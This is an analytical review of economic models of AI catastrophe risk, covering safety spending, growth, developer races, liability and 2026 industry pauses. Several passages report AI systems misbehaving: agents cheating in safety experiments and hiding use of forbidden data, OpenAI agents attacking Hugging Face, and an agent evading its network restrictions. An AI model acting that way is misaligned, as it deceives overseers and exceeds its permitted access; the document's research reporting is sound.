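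Without the approximation, the left side is about 4.2. If only one parameter changes at a time, the best budget falls to zero when the initial risk is below about 0.24%, when spending can remove less than 12% of that risk, when a year's GDP eliminates less than 15% of the removable risk, or when the value of life is below about $2.4 million. Jones draws ξ uniformly from 0 to 99%, so roughly 85% of his draws are above the 15% threshold, which partly explains why most of his runs favour spending.

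A more serious problem is that the model's recommended spending, more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade, exceeds the value of the safety it buys. Jones confirms in his August 2025 slides that, in the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $7.5 million per life, his value for a death ten years ahead, that cut is worth about $19,000 per person. Even the first dollar spent buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety.

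This appears to happen because the March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption. If the planner pays for all ten years, T drops out and the condition becomes ξ × WTP < 1. The left side is then about 0.3 at the baseline, and the best budget is zero.

This correction is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by ten. The 8.3% of GDP that the draft recommends for a 0.5% risk is therefore the correct figure for a 5% risk. A 5% risk is close to the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, although the survey did not ask about a single decade. The rough estimate also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $50 billion. It stays above zero because, at such a small budget, an elasticity of 0.01 makes the first dollars somewhat more productive than the baseline curve does.

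In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still states that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The August slides end with a more modest claim, that it is easy to justify a third of 1%, or $100 billion. Either claim could be right, but the baseline parameters do not establish either once people pay for every year of spending. Justifying either amount requires a higher risk or a larger reduction in risk per dollar.

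### An assumed effectiveness

No data series records how much a given amount of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Jones's value for ξ describes what would happen if the United States spent about $29 trillion on AI safety, far more than anyone has spent. His July slides list the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) has the same gap, but it measures safety effort in computing power and time instead of dollars. An AI company divides its chips between serving customers, research that makes its systems more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. Gan fills the gap by setting the productivity of safety research to match the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75% chance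 of losing control of AI during an 18-month surge in capability.

At that productivity, and with every chip used for safety research, the hazard halves every 2.9 months. The hazard from the last system in the scenario is about 57 times a proposed safety limit of around 1% a month, so meeting the limit takes about 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months of research. If a rival's pursuit allows one year of delay, the company has 30 months in all, and it must also develop the system in that time. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the company could not meet both the limit and the deadline.

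The assumed numbers are also hard to reconcile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which starts from the same 75% chance of catastrophe, assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, $29 trillion, multiplies the risk by 0.75. The two papers define the risk differently, so the comparison is loose, but a year of research at AI companies costs far less than a year's GDP. At least one of these numbers must be badly wrong, and no experiment has yet shown which.

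### Money, time, people and access

Jones's function has a single input, money, and a dollar buys as much safety in the last year of the decade as in the first. That would be reasonable if funding were the main constraint on safety work. Funding clearly matters to some organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that new commitments will let the non-profit expand its research considerably.

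But in Gan's model, researchers can learn only so fast at each level of capability, and the company reaches that maximum speed when all its chips work on safety. Beyond that point, a bigger budget helps only if it pays for a delay. The early months are also worth more than later ones, because what researchers learn in them protects every system that follows.

Companies directly control how they divide their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that safety gets 5% of a company's chips, customers get 45%, and capability research gets the rest. Moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main scenario, and from 25% to 14% in one with a lower starting risk. Gan presents these figures as scenario results, not estimates. Gan also notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to give, over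 four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Outsiders may struggle to check such a promise because they would have to tell safety research from capability research.

Skilled researchers are also scarce, so if safety budgets grow faster than their number, part of the money will only raise salaries. Access is a separate problem, because even a well-funded outside group cannot run experiments on a model that a company has not released. Each constraint gives a different value for ξ. The most useful evidence would come from relaxing one constraint and measuring how much safety increases.

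### What automated researchers can do

A recent experiment comes close to doing this for researchers' time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the models they worked on were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

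For each kind of failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five safety tests, and a method received no credit unless it improved the results on all of them. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

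The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. These covered seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the researchers cost $150 an hour.

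The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try again after seeing a score, but the people could not. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates the agents' score. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that one part of safety research, searching for a fix when a reliable test exists, has become much cheaper.

The experiment does not give a value for Jones's ξ, because it measures progress towards a perfect test score. If a method closes half the gap to a perfect score on deception, the chance of catastrophe might fall by half, or hardly at all if the danger lies in a behaviour that the tests don't cover. People had already identified each failure and built several tests for it. When the agents worked against only one test, their improvements did not generalise, so even for known failures the result depends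 on how good the tests are.

The hardest parts of the problem have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on these parts could contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving a company confident in a dangerous system. More research would then raise risk if it persuaded the company to release the system sooner. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden data. They could look for it because they had written explicit rules and could read the agents' code. Such checks are much weaker when nobody can say in advance what a correct answer looks like.

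### Can growth pay for safety?

Jones holds the growth rate fixed while people buy safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether growth itself eventually makes the world safer by making people richer and so willing to give up more for safety.

In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it, so consumption is C = Ax, and they give up the other 1 − x for safety, whether by spending on it or by banning dangerous activities. (Their x is therefore what people keep, whereas Jones's is what they spend on safety.) The hazard rate is

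δ = δ̄A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if people keep consuming the same share. Because β is larger than α, people can lower the hazard without becoming poorer, by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. The condition β > 1 means that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

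With α = 1 and β = 2, the values used in their simulation, consumption and the hazard both double if technology doubles and x stays the same. If people instead keep their consumption unchanged, x halves, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

A planner who maximises welfare chooses something in between. Once any sacrifice is worthwhile, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = βδv,

where γ is the risk aversion coefficient and v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the harm from the added risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5. Utility then has a ceiling, so v barely changes once people are rich enough. When consumption doubles, the left side is multiplied by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, and the hazard must fall by the same factor. To get there, technology has to grow 5.7-fold while x drops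 to 35% of its earlier value, since 5.7 × 0.35 = 2 and 5.7 × 0.35² = 0.71. At 2% growth a year, this takes about 87 years.

The hazard rises while people are too poor to give up consumption for safety, then falls. If γ is 1 or less, it falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the planner gives up no consumption for safety until about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a potentially unappealing feature of a simple model, and it does not justify delaying safety work until then.

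Faster growth lowers total risk in this model because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, the hazard is higher the next day, but the world skips the risk it would have faced during those ten years. With a hazard of 0.1% a year that grows by 2% a year, the jump raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

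The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technology instead of having it. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time it takes to develop a given set of technologies and multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1), falling if ζ is below 1 and rising if it is above 1. Jones's AI models implicitly set ζ to 1, so speed doesn't affect total risk. A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety will give up more when progress speeds up, which raises the threshold for ζ from 1 to 5 with the values above. This assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at no extra cost, which is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses but not of equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

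For AI, the weakest assumption is probably that safety speeds up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which danger grows with technology but safety improves only with time. In that case, accelerating technology can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. If safety research needs calendar time, as in Gan's model, an AI boom might be closer to this case than to one where safety and technology speed up together.

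They also assume that governments respond well to the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on future generations, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, policy is already far from the optimum that the model requires. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes a related objection to an earlier version of the work, arguing that even a rich country may keep building dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* judges that version's conclusions "not very robust" because they depend on a simple formula for the hazard.

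In a 2025 revision with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may well be high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from the same family of models that societies should increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer. The two conclusions are compatible because growth lowers risk in these models largely by making people more willing to pay for safety.

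### Actual spending

People currently spend very little on AI safety by the standards of these models. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese counts $111.2 million in AI safety grants for 2024, about 0.0004% of US GDP. The total covers charitable funds, a $10 million programme of the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. Some entries are estimates, such as the $5 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

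McAleese's total counts only grants, so it leaves out the budgets of government institutes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they do not publish. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists £100 million for the British institute, the largest budget it gives in pounds, with funding secured until 2030. More recent figures cover single organisations, such as FAR.AI's $30 million in commitments for 2025, and adding them to McAleese's total could count the same grants twice.

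These omissions matter little for the comparison with Jones. If true spending were fifty times McAleese's total, it would still be under 6% of the $100 billion a year in the August slides. Jones told Stanford GSB that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and no plausible correction to McAleese's total would close that gap.

Whether to close the gap depends on what the extra money would achieve. At $7.5 million per life, $100 billion is worth spending if it saves about 13,000 American lives on average, which requires lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the money lowers it by only 0.0012 points. So the first $100 billion would have to work at least three times as well as he assumes, or the initial risk would have to be above 3%. Counting lives in other countries would make the required reduction considerably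 smaller. The 2024 grants would be worth their cost if they lowered the chance of extinction by one in 23 million, a change that is far too small for researchers to detect.

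## Competition between developers

A planner who counts everyone's losses may slow AI down or spend heavily on making it safer. A company with rivals has less reason to do either, because a rival may take the market in the meantime. Race models show how far competition can push developers from the planner's choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of competition between AI developers. In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between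 teams. When e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capability, the outcome is easy to work out. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

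The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it ahead of the follower, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity lowers that chance to 40%.

With n teams, the leader is on average μ/(n + 1) ahead of the runner-up, so extra teams make the race closer and more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If a team cannot see how close its rival is, it does not know how much safety it must give up to win.

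*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps this set-up and adds a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits. Sharing has much the same effect as lower enmity, because developers have less reason to take risks to win if the loser also gets a share.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

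When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an invented example, the winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, every firm loses 100 if there is one, and all firms are equally likely to win. With two firms and a 10% risk of disaster, each firm expects 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35. With four firms and a 20% risk, each expects 0.8 × 25 − 20 = 0. With six firms and a 30% risk, each expects to lose about 18.

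All six firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm quits, the other five keep trying to build it. If its exit lowers the risk to 25%, the firm expects a loss of 25 and has no chance of the prize, so it stays in. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Firms suffer the disaster whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

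Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. They make it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. A plausible explanation is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer for everyone. If firms expect to gain from AGI on average, an earlier finish makes each firm's position more valuable even though it may lose the race, so it has more to protect and can put more resources into safety. If they expect a loss on average, winning is the only good outcome, so they spend the extra resources on speed.

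This complicates proposals to limit computing power. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. How many firms is too many depends on the size of the prize and how effective safety spending is, and nobody has measured either.

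### When the size of the disaster drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

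leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Leading is better than following if the first line is larger than the second. The disaster term appears in both and cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)πV > I, or

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

D has disappeared. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the first line is above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

where D still counts.

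Suppose I = $10 billion, S = 0.2, π = 0.9 and D = $1,000 billion. Leading beats following once V exceeds $18.5 billion, but deployment breaks even only at $152.8 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $38 billion and the follower $82 billion, so both want to lead. A disaster ten times as costly raises the break-even value to about $1,403 billion but doesn't change the $18.5 billion threshold.

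A nuclear standoff is different because a side can keep the peace by holding its fire. The damage from a war then counts only against attacking, so deadlier weapons make an attack less attractive. In Tan's model, the follower can't protect itself from catastrophe by holding back.

The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. Suppose a firm puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90% and its rival's at 89%. With the numbers above, that one-point difference makes it deploy at any positive V. If it instead puts the rival's chance at 95%, it deploys only once V reaches 113. A firm that fears disaster and trusts itself more than its rivals will therefore race hardest, and Tan notes that several heads of AI companies have justified their work on these grounds.

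### Whether both sides can simply wait

Tan compares leading with following, but not with a world in which nobody deploys. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, adds that option. If both sides pause, both get zero. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − q and suffers a disaster costing D with probability q. It prefers to pause, provided the other side does too, if

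q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what the other does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do the same as the other. A mutual pause can then hold without penalties, as long as each side can check on the other. If even the loser's AI could cause a disaster, pausing may be best regardless of what the rival does.

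The two models have consistent numbers but lead to different conclusions about whether trust between rivals can last. At V = 100, Tan's leader loses 38 by deploying and nothing if both wait, so it would wait if it trusted its rival to do the same. Tan discusses a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that restraint is stable when the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

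The usual preemption argument supports him if V keeps growing. Once V passes 152.8, deploying is worthwhile whatever the rival does, and the firm left behind expects to lose 72. Each firm would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss than be left behind, so deployment moves earlier until V is only 18.5. Both firms then expect to lose about 97.

This argument treats π as fixed. If waiting raises π to 0.99, the break-even value falls from 152.8 to 25. Leading beats following at values of 17 and above, so little of the dangerous region remains. Whether firms can wait safely therefore depends on how fast safety improves relative to the value of the prize, which Tan's formulas do not include. He leaves the value of waiting, and how much firms choose to invest in safety, to later work.

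### When self-interested firms pace themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race between two firms that can respond to each other as it goes on. They risk disaster only while the leader is ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm developing at full speed. Firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or developing no faster than safety research.

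Suppose that developing at full speed adds 30% a year to a firm's profits, a rival at full speed takes away 22%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. (These numbers and the constant hazard are invented.) Profits grow by 8% a year if both firms race at full speed, and by 4% if both develop only as fast as safety research. Racing therefore pays better if the hazard is below 4% a year. In that case, neither firm will keep to the pace of safety research forever, because it can do better by racing whatever its rival does.

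If the rival will race regardless, a leading firm that drops to half speed gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth. If the hazard is above 15% a year, slowing down is still worthwhile, at least for a while, so permanent racing by both firms cannot be an equilibrium. If α is the gain from a firm's own development and β is the loss from its rival's development, the two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

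Between 4% and 15%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Public promises could make the most difference in this range, since a firm that believes its rival's promise has no reason to break its own. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

The hazard has to be high before these firms slow down, because they count only their own lost profits. With these numbers, they would keep racing at a hazard of 1% a year, the figure in Jones's first growth model. Firms that also cared about the wider harm would slow down at lower hazards. The leader also keeps racing if capability is already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

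Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before anyone can respond, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing. In the invented example with a 10% discount rate, firms can sustain pacing with delays of up to about 18 months if the hazard is 5% a year, but only about nine months if the hazard is 4.5%.

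Armstrong and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that sees a close rival is tempted to gamble, and the rival cannot respond later. When teams choose repeatedly, the rival's chance to respond deters cheating. Tan expects information to have both effects. Monitoring calms the race while both sides are far from AGI, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system.

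### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons for racing, the prize and the hazard externality (the risk a lab imposes on its rivals). The model, dated November 2026, has three labs that each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it, relative to a rival, by 2.5.

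Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce risk before labs accepted it. If all three labs delay together, one of them still wins the prize, and the only cost is that profits come later, which lowers their value by 0.25% a month. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that delays alone bears the same 0.25% loss but achieves only a third of the reduction, so the industry-wide reduction would have to be 0.75 points. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction required when the labs delay together.

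| Case | Capability research, % of computing power | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.33 | 55 | 12% |
| Each lab counts the full hazard it adds | 3.1 | 37 | 33% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06 | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11 | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95 | 15 | 81% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39% of the reduction. The order matters because each force amplifies the other. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

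This breakdown is weaker evidence about the prize than it looks, because Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. That strength therefore includes the effect of every other reason for haste, including national rivalry, prestige and optimism about the risk. The calculation also assumes that labs believe the 75% figure. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past 50% even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, although for broader questions than this one.

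The effect of extra labs also depends on whether each one adds its own hazard. In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab does add hazard, labs may respond by doing less research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates for one to five labs.

One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding every lab would achieve. With three labs, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a more hopeful model by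 Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the labs in Gan's model to the common pace, because no lab could get ahead and the research would raise the risk for all of them equally. Actual open releases come late and leave much research private, so they would remove only part of the incentive to race. They also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

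### Making developers pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $800 billion causes $5 trillion of harm, a court can take everything and still recover only 16% of the loss. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of this harm by one percentage point. On average it saves society $50 billion, but it saves the firm's owners only $8 billion, so they don't buy it. If the harm were $50 trillion, the owners would still lose only $800 billion.

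Tan proposes that developers put up money before they deploy. In the earlier example, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 233. If the winner takes everything, raising the leader's threshold to that level requires an extra liability of 2D, twice one player's disaster cost. In the example, the follower keeps a fifth, and an extra liability of 1,160 is enough. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still discourage early deployment.

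The sum may be smaller than he suggests. His formula charges the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example. But he proposes that a developer forfeit its deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if the system turns out to be safe. A guaranteed loss of 116 has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing 1,160. Taking the deposit at deployment also solves a second problem, since nobody could collect the money after an extinction. The scheme requires a certificate that reliably distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones.

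Developers might still give up the deposit if losing the race meant losing everything, so Tan also considers sharing the prize. The leader would wait until V reaches 233 only if the follower got about 48% of the prize. In Gan's model, a smaller change lowers the risk. Cutting the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's value reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

These schemes need an authority strong enough to impose them, and there may be none for a race between countries. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary alternative in which a regulator acts as a broker, helping labs share computing power, data and discoveries that don't affect their rivalry. Labs would join because the broker can find partners and check compliance more cheaply than they can. Each deal would speed up AGI, so the broker would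 charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration (a Pigouvian fee) and spend the money on safety research.

Kapelko shows that Tan's suicide region exists if and only if (1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S). In the example, safety research would have to raise π from 90% to about 99.7% to eliminate the region. Kapelko proves that the fund would achieve this in a finite time if deals continued and the money didn't go to capability research. If too much of it did, more deals would make things worse.

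A more basic problem is whether labs could afford the fee. Kapelko expects the gains from a deal to exceed it comfortably. But with equal partners, both the gain and the fee rise in proportion to the size of the deal, so the size cancels out. A deal is worth the fee only if

V > λ(1 − π)D/μ,

where λ is the speed at which safety research reduces the danger and μ is the growth rate of AGI's value. If it takes ten years of research to reach π = 0.9, λ is 0.23. At 10% growth, V would have to exceed 230, above the whole suicide region, so no lab in that region would join. At 30% growth, labs would join once V passed 77. The scheme is therefore voluntary and self-financing only if AGI's value grows quickly compared with safety knowledge.

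### Testing the shared assumptions

In most of these models, the winner gets a large advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports valuations of about 75 times annual revenue for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI. These valuations show that investors expect a very large market, but they don't show how many firms will share it. Investors might value several companies highly because they expect all of them to prosper, or because each has some chance of capturing the whole market.

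A lead in capability may also not last. A report from RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage" that rivals can never overcome. A decisive advantage requires capability, real-world deployment and reinvestment to reinforce one another, so finishing first is not enough. Tan's result still holds if the leader's advantage is smaller. If the follower gets 40% of the value instead of 20%, leading is better than following once V reaches 56, but deployment doesn't break even until V reaches 204, which leaves a wide range in which both players race at a loss.

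Little direct evidence supports the assumption that safety work slows progress. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. That decision shows that one company changed its priorities, but it doesn't show how much safety work slows development. Neglecting safety can also cause delays, as OpenAI found in 2026 when misbehaving agents forced it to stop training. If safety work prevents such stoppages, a developer that wants to win has its own reason to invest in it, and the models overstate the conflict between safety and speed.

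Safety work can also encourage labs to move faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, because the lower hazard makes speed less risky. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%, but by less than it would if labs had not sped up.

The models' weakest assumption is probably that everyone knows the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see exactly how far capability is ahead of safety, and in Tan's model, the players know π. Real developers have no such measure. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given probabilities of catastrophe of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero".

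Disagreement makes restraint harder because the most optimistic developer can start a race alone. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly believing that a dangerous system is safe and deploying it. The chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The chance rises as developers are added, even if none of them cares about winning.

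### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026, but only briefly and mostly alone. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

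Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end the race, will change its course only if they change the payoffs. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with this, because an attack by its own agents exposes it to investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. Its rivals don't share these costs, so the costs don't cancel out. The pauses show that private costs can stop a leading developer for weeks, but not that a danger it shares with everyone else would.

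In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, and that an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Developers' calls for pacing can therefore be both sincere and self-interested.

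Anthropic itself promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a narrower commitment than a slowdown, and OpenAI promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators could help sustain pacing by revealing progress before deployment. But this works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. Otherwise, rivals would take as long as before to discover that the company has sped up.

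On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. However, the risk would fall only to 54% if audits raised every lab's safety share to 25%, compared with 4% if labs also followed a common rule on speed.

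Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail because any lab could gain by breaking it. This result depends on the model's assumption that each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so rivals cannot punish a lab that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish cheating, and a voluntary promise to pace development may hold in the middle range of hazards. The accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, which could help companies form the expectations that support such a promise, although Gan notes that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it gives rivals no direct way to check one another's pace.

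## Adoption and the spread of capabilities

Race models usually end when a developer deploys its system, but how much harm follows also depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and how soon the people it could hurt are ready for it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had two OpenAI models try to break into a well-protected simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

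The danger from such a model depends on who can use it and how, as well as on its score. A security team could use it to find holes in its own network, while a criminal who can't get past the safeguards gains much less from it. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the safety debate has neglected use and misuse because it concentrates on AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Such systems also deserve attention, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a hostile user directing them.

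### How a product spreads

The standard model of how a product spreads comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, who published it in 1969. Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The last term, 1 − F, is the share who have not adopted yet, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. Some people adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps because of advertising, and p measures how many. Others copy existing users, and q measures the strength of that imitation.

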